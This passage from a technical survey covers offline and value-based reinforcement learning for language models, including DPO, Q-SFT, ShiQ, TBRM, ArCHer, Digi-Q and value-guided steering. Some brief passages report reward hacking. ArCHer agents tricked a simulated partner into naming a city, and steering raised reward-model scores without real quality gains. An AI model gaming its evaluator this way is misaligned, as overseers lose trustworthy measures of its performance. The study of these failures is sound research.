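Under the token-level equation, each token's log ratio also measures how much that token changed the expected outcome. To see whether a DPO model learns this, Rafailov and colleagues trained one with 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level position to a management one. The token scores identified both errors and stayed similar for the other tokens. With only a few examples, this is an illustration rather than a measurement. DPO's loss constrains only the totals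 for whole replies, so the division of credit among tokens depends on what the network has learned from other replies.

### Q-SFT trains probabilities to be values

DPO needs people to compare two replies to the same prompt. A log of sales conversations usually contains one reply per context, with a reward that comes much later. Q-SFT (Q-learning via supervised fine-tuning) is designed for such logs. It first rescales the rewards so that every return lies between 0 and 1 and a probability can represent a value.

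Ordinary fine-tuning on logged tokens teaches a model the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta(a|s)$. Suppose each logged token instead receives a weight $w$, and an unused dummy token receives the remaining $1-w$. The model's probability for the logged token then converges to $w\,\pi_\beta(a|s)$. If $w$ is the token's value, dividing this probability by $\pi_\beta(a|s)$ recovers the value.

The actual loss has no dummy token and spreads the remaining weight equally over the rest of the vocabulary $A$:

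$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_D\left[B \log p_\theta(a|s) + \frac{1-B}{|A|-1}\sum_{b \neq a} \log p_\theta(b|s)\right], \qquad B = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \frac{p_{\bar\theta}(a'|s')}{\pi_\beta(a'|s')}$$

The weight $B$ is the usual Q-learning target, with the ratio $p/\pi_\beta$ in place of a Q-value. A separately fine-tuned model supplies $\pi_\beta$, and the bar again marks a slow-moving target copy.

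For example, suppose people write one token 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, and the tokens' targets are 0.5 and 0.9. The loss is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of about 0.30 and 0.36 and spreads the other 0.34 over the rest of the vocabulary. Dividing 0.30 by 0.6 and 0.36 by 0.4 gives back the targets, 0.5 and 0.9. If every target were 1, this would be the ordinary fine-tuning loss, so the pretrained output layer is a natural starting point.

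### A guarantee with a gap

Hong and colleagues state that, with enough data, the learned probabilities satisfy

$$Q^*(s,a) \;\geq\; p_\theta(a|s) \;\geq\; \pi_\beta(a|s)\, Q^*(s,a)$$

for every token whose value is at least $1/(|A|-1)$. The method would then never overestimate. The lower bound follows easily, because the weight that a token receives from other tokens' leftovers can only raise its probability.

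The upper bound holds for the last token of an episode, but the proof does not establish it for earlier tokens. The proof shows that $p$ is no higher than the target, but the target contains the ratio $p/\pi_\beta$, which can be much too high for rare tokens. In the example above, with a vocabulary of 20,000, each unused token receives a probability of about 0.000017. If $\pi_\beta$ gives one of these tokens a probability of one in a million, the ratio is 17, although no true value can exceed 1, and taking the maximum would select that token. Q-SFT therefore brings back the search over the whole vocabulary that ILQL had removed from its training targets. A threshold like the one in the benchmark's discrete BCQ would exclude such tokens, but the published algorithm has none.

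Errors have less room to do harm when the model generates text. Q-SFT combines the two networks as

$$\hat\pi(a|s) \propto \pi_\beta(a|s)\, e^{\eta\, p_\theta(a|s)}$$

where $\eta$ is the steering strength. Because $p_\theta$ cannot exceed 1, no token's weight can rise by more than a factor of $e^\eta$. Hong and colleagues used an $\eta$ of 1 for most tasks, which allows a factor of 2.7, so a one-in-a-million token stays extremely rare whatever the network believes about it. For Wordle and chess they used 4 and 8, which allow factors of 55 and about 3,000.

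The same formula also limits how much the probability of good tokens increases. In the two-token example with an $\eta$ of 1, the better token's probability rises only from 40 to 41 per cent. Its value is almost twice as high as the other token's, but $p_\theta$ also reflects how often people wrote each token, which nearly cancels that advantage. Small shifts can add up over the many tokens of a conversation, though it is not obvious that they explain the gains Hong and colleagues report.

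### Results against ILQL

Most of the language experiments used GPT-2 medium, with 345 million parameters. For ALFWorld, a set of household tasks with text and images, Hong and colleagues used LLaVA-1.6, which also processes images. The last column shows results for much larger models that were given instructions and examples but not trained on the tasks: GPT-3.5 for the games and GPT-4V for ALFWorld. The ALFWorld figures are averages over six types of task.

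| Task | Fine-tuning | ILQL | Q-SFT | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, average reward | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Wordle, average reward | −3.81 | −2.08 | −2.11 | −4.96 |
| 20 Questions, average reward | −17.3 | −14.2 | −13.1 | −13.2 |
| ALFWorld, tasks completed | 13.7% | 9.5% | 22.0% | 20.7% |

The chess and Wordle models started from random weights because the notation of these games looks nothing like ordinary text, so these two rows compare only the learning rules. ILQL and Q-SFT were level in Wordle. Q-SFT was ahead in chess, but every method's chess score was below the logged players' average of 0.21.

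If Q-SFT's gains come from pretrained likelihoods, they should be largest on the other two tasks, and on ALFWorld they were. ILQL completed fewer tasks there than plain fine-tuning, and Q-SFT completed more than twice as many as ILQL. Hong and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models up to about five times larger on only a tenth of the 20 Questions log. Q-SFT clearly beat ILQL with the larger models, as expected if it retains more of what they learned in pretraining.

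The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because Q-SFT and ILQL differ not only in their output layer but also in their loss, target and way of generating text. Testing a version of Q-SFT with a new head would separate these effects. The comparison also lacks a Monte Carlo critic, which had beaten ILQL at 20 Questions in *LMRL Gym*, so Q-SFT's lead in that game does not show that bootstrapping helped.

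On WebShop, Q-SFT scored 0.63, compared with 0.55 for fine-tuning and 0.57 for an offline version of ArCHer, which trains separate value networks. Without pretraining, it completed 94 and 64 per cent of attempts on two robot tasks, compared with 92 and 68 per cent for a Q-learning method built for robots. The loss evidently works as a general learning rule, although its guarantee is weaker than stated.

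### Fitting the identity by squared error

Q-SFT removes the value head but still needs two models to generate text and a third copy during training. Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025), in *ShiQ*, also object that it adds the reference model only at the end, so even perfect training would not produce the best KL-regularised policy. Their alternative belongs to a family of methods that apply the whole-reply identity directly. If $R = V + \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ must hold for the best policy, one can square the difference between the two sides and minimise it:

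$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,R) \sim D}\left[\left(R - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} - V(x)\right)^2\right]$$

Each record needs only a prompt, a reply and a reward. Generation needs only the tuned model.

This loss can recover the best policy from poor data without using a maximum or an expectile. Suppose a prompt has two possible replies, equally likely under the reference, with rewards of 1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 1. The best policy gives them probabilities of 73 and 27 per cent, and $V(x)$ is 0.62. Subtracting the log ratio from the reward gives 0.62 for both replies. Because the equation holds for each reply separately, it doesn't matter how often each occurs in the logged data. By contrast, a Monte Carlo critic would put the prompt's value at 0.1 if nine in ten logged replies were bad.

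Clavier and colleagues tested this property on a toy problem with three options worth 2.5, 2 and 1, where most of the data came from the worst option. ShiQ found the right policy, but DPO converged to a wrong one because the simulated judges always chose the better option, which violates the Bradley–Terry model.

The methods in the family differ mainly in how they obtain $V(x)$. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (TBRM; Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) computes it from the tuned model's logits, as $\beta$ times their log-sum-exp before the first token of the reply. Direct reward optimisation (DRO, 2024) trains a separate network for it. Contrastive policy gradient (CoPG, 2024) replaces it with a second reply's reward minus that reply's log-ratio term, so it needs pairs of replies to the same prompt, as DPO does.

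ShiQ also uses the logits, but subtracts the reference model's log-sum-exp from the tuned model's. Pretraining leaves the log-sum-exp arbitrary, because adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change the probabilities. If every reward were zero, the reference model would already be the best policy, but a loss with the raw log-sum-exp would still be positive and would push the tuned model away from it. With the subtraction, the starting loss is zero in that case.

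ShiQ's other change is to include a squared term for every position in the reply, each covering the text from that position to the end. This lets it use rewards that arrive partway through the reply. Every term also contains the final reward, whereas a loss over single transitions would carry that reward back about one token per update.

DQO and OREO, both from 2024, are closer to earlier methods. Yuan and colleagues class them with soft actor-critic methods, which learn a value function alongside the policy. Clavier and colleagues note that DQO reweights logged text by how likely the current policy is to write it, which can give its updates high variance.

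### Tests on preferences, tools and mathematics

Clavier and colleagues ran their experiments offline with 7-billion-parameter models from Cohere. On two public datasets of helpful and harmless replies, ShiQ earned about as much reward as CoPG without needing paired replies, while DPO and DRO reached a narrower range of rewards. A separate reward model scored the replies to 128 prompts.

ShiQ's advantage was clearer when rewards came at several points. In a small grid world with a reward of 4 along the way and another of 3 at the end, only ShiQ consistently collected both, because DPO and CoPG learned only from the total reward. On BFCL-V3, which tests whether a model can call software functions correctly over several turns, ShiQ earned higher rewards than CoPG and a multi-turn version of DPO.

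Yuan and colleagues tested TBRM by training Qwen2.5-Math models on about 17,400 mathematics problems. They compared it with PPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to each problem and rewards each one relative to the group. The table shows accuracy averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Answers per problem in training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
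|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.8% | 25.8% |
| PPO | 1 | 32.9% | 41.9% |
| TBRM | 1 | 33.8% | 42.9% |
| GRPO | 4 | 34.6% | 44.1% |
| TBRM | 4 | 35.3% | 45.4% |

TBRM led by about a point when the methods used the same number of answers per problem, but another training run might change that margin. The reductions in memory use and training time are more convincing. With one answer per problem, TBRM used a third less GPU memory than PPO because it has no critic, and it trained about three times as fast as GRPO did with four answers per problem.

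The losses can use old data, but this experiment generated new answers from the current model at every step and checked them automatically. When the model valued an answer too highly, the next batch could correct it. The results therefore show that the squared loss can train a reasoning model, but they are little evidence of how well it would learn from a fixed dataset.

Follow-up work is still scarce. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) applies TBRM to arithmetic. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the wider field, describes value-based methods for language models as largely unexplored.

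### Probability can still move outside the log

Neither DPO nor the squared losses take a maximum over the vocabulary, so an absurd token cannot raise a training target as it did in Q-learning. But these losses compare the model with its reference only on logged replies. Because a model's probabilities must add up to one, lowering the total probability of those replies raises that of other text. No term in the loss measures the divergence there, even though the derivation included a KL penalty. Ψ-learning on a fixed log had the same weakness.

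DPO can make both replies in a pair less likely. Suppose the preferred reply falls from 10 to 5 per cent and the rejected reply from 10 to 1 per cent. The loss improves because the preferred reply is now five times as likely as the rejected one, but 14 per cent of the total probability has moved to replies that nobody compared.

Practitioners had noticed that the probabilities of preferred replies often fall during DPO training, and Rafailov and colleagues offer an explanation. The log ratio, averaged over the reference model's own replies, equals minus a KL divergence, so it must fall once the policy moves away from the reference. People often fine-tune the reference on the preferred replies before DPO, so those replies lose probability, while what Rafailov and colleagues call "extrapolated responses" gain it.

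Searching for the most probable reply worsens this exposure because it reintroduces a maximum. When Rafailov and colleagues had their summarising model keep the five most probable partial texts at each step, its win rate against the human-preferred summaries rose by 10 to 15 per cent, as judged by GPT-4. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and won less often, which the researchers regard as a sign of over-optimisation.

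The squared losses are underdetermined in a different way. If the log has one reply per prompt, with a reward of 1, the loss is zero both when $V(x)$ is 1 and the policy hasn't changed, and when $V(x)$ is 0 and the reply has become $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely. Only generalisation across similar prompts can determine which solution is reached, just as ILQL depended on it when every conversation occurred once.

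The formal guarantees reflect the same problem. ShiQ's guarantee requires the data to contain every reply the reference model could generate. A language model gives every possible reply some probability, so no real log meets this requirement. TBRM's error bound includes a factor that measures how much the text of candidate policies differs from the logged text, and this factor is infinite if a candidate can generate text absent from the data.

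The factor can be enormous even when the data cover a reply. Yuan and colleagues prove that it depends on how often the two policies reach each state and choose each action there, not on the probabilities of whole trajectories. This helps when many paths lead to the same state, but in text a state is everything written so far, so only one path leads to it. Suppose the logged speakers chose each of a reply's 30 tokens half the time and the new policy always chooses them. The new policy is then about a billion times as likely to write the whole reply, and the factor is at least that large.

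### When another speaker answers

The clean sum along a reply requires each token to lead to one known next state. Once the bot ends its turn and a buyer answers, the identity contains the average value over all possible answers, while the log contains one of them. Adding up a whole conversation then leaves an extra term:

$$R = V(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \sum_k \left(V(s'_k) - \mathbb{E}\left[V(s'_k)\right]\right)$$

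Here the log ratio covers all the bot's tokens, and the last sum measures luck, meaning how much better each of the other speaker's answers was than expected. In the phone sale, asking 120 dollars was worth 3.1 points on average. Luck adds 5.8 points if the buyer accepts and subtracts 23.1 if he walks away. DPO subtracts one conversation from another, which cancels $V(x)$ but not the luck in either one.

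A squared loss also handles such luck badly. Suppose a seller's message leads with equal probability to an answer worth 10 or one worth 0. The loss fits the message's value to the values of both answers, and fits those to the rewards that follow. It is lowest when the message has the correct value of 5 but the answers have values of 7.5 and 2.5 instead of 10 and 0. The loss pulls the answers' values toward the message's value because that reduces the mismatch between them. Q-learning avoids this by treating the later value as a fixed target.

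*Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* explains that an unbiased gradient for the squared loss would need two independent samples of the next state after the same action. A log contains only one buyer's reply to each message. The paper argues that TBRM avoids this problem by working with whole trajectories. This is true for a mathematical answer, which the model writes without interruption, and Yuan and colleagues explicitly assume deterministic transitions.

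In a negotiation, a whole-trajectory loss could do subtler harm. $V(x)$ cannot account for luck in the buyer's answer, because it depends only on the prompt, but the log ratios of the seller's later tokens can. After an unlucky answer, the loss would therefore lower the probability of the seller's next reply, even if it was the best one available. If the log has no other reply in that context, the lost probability goes to untried text.

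ShiQ's terms for later positions reduce this effect because they start after the buyer has answered, but its earlier terms still include the randomness of that answer. Clavier and colleagues note that their results generally extend to random transitions. The identity holds on average, but squaring its error on single outcomes introduces the bias described above. Their multi-turn test used software functions, whose responses are much more predictable than a buyer's.

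Q-SFT works better with an unpredictable partner. Its loss is linear in the target $B$, and a separate copy of the network supplies that target, so good and bad answers average out correctly over many similar conversations. The maximum inside the target is still its weakness, because it can select a token that no speaker in the log wrote.

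## Separate value models for agents and for decoding, 2024 to 2026

Q-SFT and ShiQ put values inside the language model. Other methods keep a separate value model and use it in one of two ways. In multi-turn agents, which carry out tasks by asking questions, browsing websites or operating a phone, the value model helps train the policy and is not used afterwards. In steering, it adjusts the language model's probabilities during generation, as in ILQL.

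### ArCHer: a critic for replies, a policy for tokens

CHAI could only choose among replies from a frozen language model. Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, use a similar critic to train the language model itself, so that good replies become more common. The critic treats a whole reply as one action and learns two quantities:

$$Q(s,a) \approx r + \gamma V(s'), \qquad V(s) \approx \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[Q(s,a)\right]$$

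The state value is an average over replies sampled from the current policy, so the target contains no maximum. During policy training, the language model generates a reply and the critic calculates its advantage, $Q - V$. REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient rule, then makes every token of the reply more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Value errors therefore pass backwards once per turn instead of once per token. Zhou, Zanette and colleagues prove an upper bound on the squared error of the estimated advantages. The bound for a token-level critic is larger by a factor of $\gamma\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the maximum length of a reply. With a maximum of 64 tokens and a discount factor of 0.95, the factor is 7.6. These are upper bounds, so the real errors may differ by much less.

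Most of the ArCHer experiments were online. A GPT-2 policy played 20 Questions, guessed cities, solved a text-based murder mystery and shopped on WebShop, while the critic kept learning from stored past attempts. In 20 Questions, ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000 samples to reach a score that PPO reached after more than 100,000, because PPO discards old data after each update. That score was a modest −17 or so, close to the −16.8 that plain imitation of logged games scored in the same paper. An online version of CHAI with five candidates improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower score on the harder tasks, which is consistent with the limits of choosing among only five candidates.

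The agents also found weaknesses in their simulated partners. In the city game, the agent learned to trick the partner into naming the city, so the researchers replaced any answer containing the name with a refusal. In one game at the end of training, the agent still won by repeating "Is the city you are from Taipei" many times without a break, and the partner answered yes.

### What happens to ArCHer without new data

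To learn from a fixed log, Zhou, Zanette and colleagues replace the average in $V$ with an upper expectile, as in implicit Q-learning, and train the policy by advantage-weighted regression on logged replies. They test several combinations on the simulated 20 Questions games from *LMRL Gym*. A player loses a point for each question that does not correctly guess the answer, so the worst score is −20.

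| Critic | Policy training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Upper expectile | Advantage-weighted regression | −14.1 |
| Single-step | Advantage-weighted regression | −14.5 |
| Upper expectile | REINFORCE plus imitation | −15.3 |
| None | Filtered fine-tuning | −15.4 |
| None | Imitation | −16.8 |
| Upper expectile | REINFORCE | −20 |

The best and worst results use the same kind of critic. Under REINFORCE, the policy can write replies that are absent from the log, and it is rewarded whenever the critic overrates one. Because the log is fixed, it provides no new data to correct the mistake. Adding an imitation loss prevented the collapse but left the score barely better than that of filtering.

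The upper expectile improved on a single-step critic by only 0.4 of a question, and the table has no margins of error. Zhou, Zanette and colleagues call the offline study preliminary. ArCHer is mainly an online method. It makes good use of old data but still needs thousands of interactions.

### Digi-Q: learning from logged phone use

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Digi-Q*, train an agent to operate an Android phone using only logged attempts by an existing agent, AutoUI. The agent sees a screenshot and writes a command, such as a click at certain coordinates. The log contains 1,296 attempts at web-shopping tasks. For a second set of general tasks, the paper gives 1,008 attempts in one place and 1,296 in another. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged each attempt, giving a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

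The critic starts from LLaVA-1.5, a model that processes images and text. Without further training, this model often fails to predict whether a click will open a new page. Bai and colleagues therefore first train it to predict whether an action will visibly change the screen, using labels calculated from the pixels of successive screenshots. They then freeze it and train a small network on top, with about 1 per cent of the parameters, using ArCHer's two equations. When they instead trained all of a 3-billion-parameter model by bootstrapping, more computation eventually made the critic less accurate.

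In Digi-Q's published algorithm, the critic finishes training before the policy changes. The critic's state value is an average over actions from the starting policy, so Digi-Q bootstraps but improves on the logged behaviour only once. The critic evaluates some actions that are not in the log, but they come from the kind of agent that produced it, and averaging does not favour overestimated actions as taking a maximum would.

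To extract a policy, the program draws 16 candidate actions per screen from AutoUI. The new policy learns to imitate the candidate with the highest Q-value, provided its advantage is clearly positive. GPT-Critic similarly trains on selected replies.

The main competing method, *DigiRL* (2024), uses advantage-weighted regression with state values and an automatic curriculum. The table shows the percentage of test tasks each method completed, and the figures for the offline methods are averages over three training runs.

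| Method | General tasks | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|
| AutoUI, the starting agent | 22.9 | 25.0 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 54.5 ± 1.3 | 43.8 ± 1.7 |
| DigiRL, offline | 59.0 ± 4.7 | 47.6 ± 4.2 |
| Digi-Q, offline | 71.2 ± 2.1 | 58.0 ± 2.1 |
| DigiRL, with new interaction | 74.5 ± 2.6 | 57.3 ± 3.1 |

Digi-Q nearly matched a method that could train by interacting with the phone. However, Gemini judged success in both training and testing, so an agent that had learned to satisfy Gemini's mistaken judgments would still receive credit. The log also suited the method unusually well, because the same agent produced both the logged actions and the candidate actions. Actions logged from humans would differ more from the candidates.

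### Why bootstrapping worked better on a phone

On web shopping, Bai and colleagues also trained the critic by the Monte Carlo method, using observed returns without bootstrapping. The resulting agent completed 37.5 per cent of tasks, 20.5 percentage points fewer than Digi-Q. In the dialogues of *LMRL Gym*, however, the Monte Carlo method had beaten ILQL.

One likely reason is how Digi-Q defines a state. Its critic receives the task, the last two screenshots and the last action, but not the full history. Two attempts that reach the same search page by different routes therefore arrive at nearly the same state, whereas two conversations almost never do. The small log may also have contributed, because returns from 1,296 attempts that each end in a 0 or a 1 are noisy. Bai and colleagues found that the Monte Carlo critic often misjudged individual actions.

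The policy extraction method mattered even more. With the same critic, the agent trained with REINFORCE completed 37.5 per cent of tasks and the one trained with advantage-weighted regression completed 19.4 per cent, below the starting agent's 25 per cent. Bai and colleagues think advantage-weighted regression keeps the policy too close to the logged behaviour. Their measurements support this only weakly, because the KL divergence from that behaviour was 2.84 for advantage-weighted regression, 3.28 for Digi-Q and 7.15 for REINFORCE. The advantage-weighted policy moved nearly as far as Digi-Q's but performed worse, so the direction of the change must have mattered too. Raising the number of candidates from 1 to 16 improved Digi-Q at every step tested.

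### Steering with values fitted to final rewards

Later steering methods have kept ILQL's way of generating text more than its way of learning values. They often skip bootstrapping and train the value model to predict the final reward from each partial text.

The simplest target is the average reward that the reference model earns when it continues from that point. Controlled decoding, or CD (2023), steers with such averages, but Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, object that they do not give the best policy under a KL penalty. The averages assume that steering will stop after the current token. Because each token within a reply leads to one known next state, the correct value has a simple form that needs no bootstrapping:

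$$Q^*(s,a) = \eta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{R/\eta} \mid s,a\right]$$

Here $R$ is the final reward and $\eta$ is the weight of the KL penalty, so a small $\eta$ means strong steering. The expectation is over only the reference model's continuations. Q♯ learns the distribution of their rewards by supervised learning, and one trained network works for any $\eta$.

For a reward of 0 or 1, the network only has to learn the probability $p$ that the reference model will succeed after a given token. The token's weight is its reference probability times $1 - p + p\,e^{1/\eta}$. Suppose the reference model gives two tokens equal probability, and succeeds 50 per cent of the time after one and 10 per cent after the other. With an $\eta$ of 0.1, Q♯ picks the better token 83 per cent of the time, while steering with averages picks it 98 per cent of the time. As $\eta$ shrinks, Q♯ never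 favours the better token by more than five to one, because continued steering can still reach a correct answer after the other token, whereas the probability that steering with averages picks the better token approaches 1.

This also limits the damage from an incorrect value estimate. However small $\eta$ is, Q♯ can multiply a token's probability by at most one divided by the average estimated success rate in that context. If that average is 50 per cent, a one-in-a-million token stays below two in a million even if its own estimated success rate is 100 per cent. The limit applies to each token separately, and it is much looser for problems that the reference model rarely solves.

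The formula fails when another speaker is involved. In the phone sale, with an $\eta$ of 1, it values the risky offer of 120 dollars at 8.7, although the true average is 3.1. It therefore ranks that offer above asking 100 dollars, which yields a certain 7.4. The error arises because the formula treats the buyer's acceptance as something the seller can choose. Zhou, Wang and colleagues therefore restrict their method to deterministic transitions.

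Q♯ collects its training data online. In each round, the steered model writes the start of an answer, the reference model finishes it, and the program records the reward. The value model therefore trains on contexts that its own steering produces, whereas CD learns only from text that the reference model wrote alone.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues tested steering on a path-finding puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central point. Ordinary pretraining teaches a model to pick the first step at random, so with five paths it is right a fifth of the time. Q♯ reached nearly perfect accuracy, while REINFORCE did no better than the random first step. CD did about as well as Q♯, so the puzzle is evidence for steering with values in general, not for the corrected formula. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Q♯ had higher accuracy and a smaller KL divergence than CD. In other experiments,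 a value model with 1 billion parameters improved a language model with 70 billion, so the extra computation was small relative to that of the main model.

### Should every prefix have the same target?

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, train value models on a fixed dataset of about 117,000 prompts and replies, which a reward model scored. They object to the usual loss, which asks the value model to predict the same final reward $R$ from every prefix of a reply. In their view, this ignores how much each token contributed. Their alternative requires only the average of the predictions over a reply's $T$ tokens to match the reward:

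$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_D\left[\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} V_\theta(x, y_{\leq t}) - R(x,y)\right)^2\right]$$

In principle, the usual loss is already correct. Suppose all replies share a first token, and the second token decides whether the reward is 1 or 0, with equal probability. The usual loss is lowest when the first prefix has a value of 0.5 and the complete replies have values of 1 and 0, which are the true expected rewards. These values do not minimize the new loss, because they average 0.75 and 0.25 over the two tokens instead of 1 and 0. Many other combinations give a new loss of zero, such as 0.5 for the first prefix and 1.5 and −0.5 for the complete replies.

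The practical case for the new loss is stronger. Long prefixes rarely occur twice, so each usually has only one reward, and the usual value models gave nearly the same value to every token after the first few. When Hu and colleagues inserted the phrase "Banana elephant purple." halfway through replies, the usual model for Qwen3-1.7B lowered its values by 1.3 standard deviations on one dataset, while the model with the new loss lowered them by 4.8. When the phrase came at the very start of a reply, the usual model reacted more strongly than the new one.

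Values trained with the new loss also steered better. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, replies from Qwen3-1.7B were scored with a separate reward model. Steering every token raised the average score from 1.81 to 3.13 with the usual loss and to 5.53 with the new one. Part of the new loss's advantage may come from stronger steering. In the two-token example, it doubles the difference in value between the good and the bad reply, which has the same effect as doubling the steering strength, and the comparison didn't adjust the strength to account for this.

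### How steering exploits value errors

Let $\beta$ again be ILQL's multiplier, so a larger $\beta$ means stronger steering. Suppose the true values of the plausible next tokens have variance $s^2$, the value model adds independent errors with variance $e^2$, and both are normally distributed. Weighting the tokens by $\exp(\beta Q)$ then raises the average estimated value by $\beta(s^2 + e^2)$ but the average true value by only $\beta s^2$. If the two variances are equal, half of the estimated gain is false at any $\beta$.

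In this calculation the text still improves as $\beta$ grows, because the errors stay the same size. In practice, a larger $\beta$ leads the model to write less likely tokens, so the prefixes that follow resemble the value model's training data less. The value model's errors are probably larger on those prefixes, and the larger $\beta$ also gives them more weight. Steering can also damage qualities that the reward does not measure.

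ARGS, an earlier method, has this problem from the start because it applies a reward model for complete replies to unfinished ones. In tests by Hu and colleagues, it lowered Qwen3-1.7B's AlpacaEval score from 1.81 to −9.57. When they steered every token with their own value models, raising $\beta$ considerably lowered the AlpacaEval scores of two Qwen3 models. The models' output kept becoming less varied as $\beta$ rose from 0.5 to 4, even where the scores had stopped improving.

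Hu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to rate 100 replies per condition on a scale of 1 to 10. For Qwen3-4B on AlpacaEval, the reward rose without a matching improvement in quality.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Reward model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.39 | 7.17 |
| Base model, every token steered | 9.70 | 7.18 |
| Base model, selected tokens steered | 11.07 | 7.69 |
| Official post-trained model | 10.06 | 7.62 |

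Steering every token brought the base model's reward almost to the post-trained model's, but its GPT-4o score did not improve. In the other five combinations of model and test, both scores rose. Hu and colleagues conclude that the two scores largely agree and that their gains are not specific to one reward model. That conclusion is reasonable for selective steering, but the second row of the table is an exception. The reward models used for training and testing also belong to the same series, so they may share some faults.

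### Steering only where the model is uncertain

As a remedy, Hu and colleagues propose leaving most tokens unsteered. Their program steers only when the entropy of the language model's next-token distribution exceeds a threshold, and then considers only the ten most likely tokens. Most models did best with 20 to 80 per cent of their tokens steered. Steering the same share of tokens, chosen at random, worked less well. Steering only the first few tokens worked for refusing harmful requests but not for general helpfulness.

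High entropy may be a good signal for when to steer because a value error does less harm when several tokens are plausible. If the language model gives one token a probability of 99 per cent and another 0.1 per cent, the second is probably a mistake. At a $\beta$ of 1, a false advantage of 6.9 makes the two equally likely. Steering moved some models' average scores by more than 20 points, so errors of this size are plausible. If two tokens each have a probability of 50 per cent, the same error only replaces one reasonable word with another. Selective steering also tolerated a larger $\beta$ than steering every token.

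Steering only some tokens also saves computation. With a value model as large as the language model, scoring ten candidates adds about ten forward passes for each steered token. Steering 20 per cent of tokens therefore adds about two passes per token on average, and in most tests this matched choosing the best of eight complete replies. Smaller value models reduce the computation further, and one with 4 billion parameters successfully guided a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

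Selective steering can also improve the candidates in best-of-$N$ sampling, so fewer are needed. The combination cut Qwen3-4B's sampling time from 85 seconds to 9 at matched quality. Memory use rose from 8.6 to 19.7 gigabytes because the value model has to stay loaded alongside the language model.

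## Why production alignment took other routes

Value models can train an agent or steer a finished language model, but companies have mostly trained their chatbots with other methods. The ones they have published are PPO, DPO, GRPO and fine-tuning on filtered answers. Several explanations are plausible, though some fit the early years better than the later ones.

### What developers have disclosed

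OpenAI brought reinforcement learning into large-scale language-model training in 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. People compared replies to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model on their choices. It then used PPO to train the language model to write replies that the reward model scored highly. Later developers published alternatives.

| Model | Year | Method after initial supervised fine-tuning |
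|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (OpenAI) | 2022 | PPO with a learned reward model |
| Helpful and harmless assistant (Anthropic) | 2022 | PPO with a learned reward model |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 2024 | Fine-tuning on filtered answers, and DPO |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 2025 | GRPO, mainly with automatically checked answers |
| GPT-4o updates (OpenAI) | 2025 | Reinforcement learning with several reward signals, algorithm not named |

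Yang and colleagues report in their survey that GRPO and its variants had become the default for language models by 2026, whereas methods that learn value functions dominate reinforcement learning in other domains.

Companies that keep their models private usually disclose less. Willison, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, praised the detail in OpenAI's account of its GPT-4o updates, but even that account does not name the learning algorithm. Companies also rarely say how they weight their rewards or how much they learn from users' conversations. Outsiders therefore cannot rule out that some commercial systems use learned Q-values.

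A lack of software does not explain why production alignment took other routes. Both trlx and the open-source library AgileRL support ILQL, and AgileRL's *Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL)* documents a ready-made class for it. The default network is a GPT-2 configuration, the kind of model that Snell and colleagues used in 2022. A developer could easily try the method, but would have to adapt it to a much larger model.

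### What PPO kept from KL-control

Most early production systems kept the KL penalty. Korbak and colleagues list Jaques and colleagues' work on melodies and chatbots alongside a 2019 project in which Daniel Ziegler and others trained GPT-2 on human preferences with PPO. InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant then used variations of the same penalty. The direct influence of Jaques's work is harder to establish, because KL-control comes from older control theory. The 2019 paper mentions the best policy under the penalty without deriving it or citing a source.

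The KL penalty was easy to transfer from Q-learning to PPO. It contains the policy's own probabilities, so it changes whenever the policy does, but Korbak and colleagues show that this dependence adds a term to the gradient that averages to zero. A program can therefore subtract the penalty from the reward and run an ordinary policy-gradient method.

The KL penalty works better with fresh samples. In the 2019 chatbots, the training target included the prior's probability only for logged tokens, so the values of other tokens could drift. PPO calculates the penalty on text that the current policy has just generated. If the policy starts to favour a token that is unlikely under the prior, that token soon appears in the samples and is penalised.

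PPO also has a critic, but uses it differently from ILQL. The critic estimates only the state value $V(s)$, and PPO uses it to judge whether a sampled reply turned out better or worse than expected. The usual estimate of a token's advantage is

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \geq 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much the estimate relies on the critic. If $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are both 1, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the reward that followed minus $V(s_t)$. An error in $V(s_t)$ then adds noise but does not favour any particular token, because $V(s_t)$ is the same whichever token the policy chooses. With a smaller $\lambda$, the critic's errors can bias training, but the critic keeps learning from new samples.

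PPO uses its critic to evaluate only tokens that the policy wrote, so it avoids the search over 20,000 mostly untested values that made offline Q-learning fragile.

### One reply at a time

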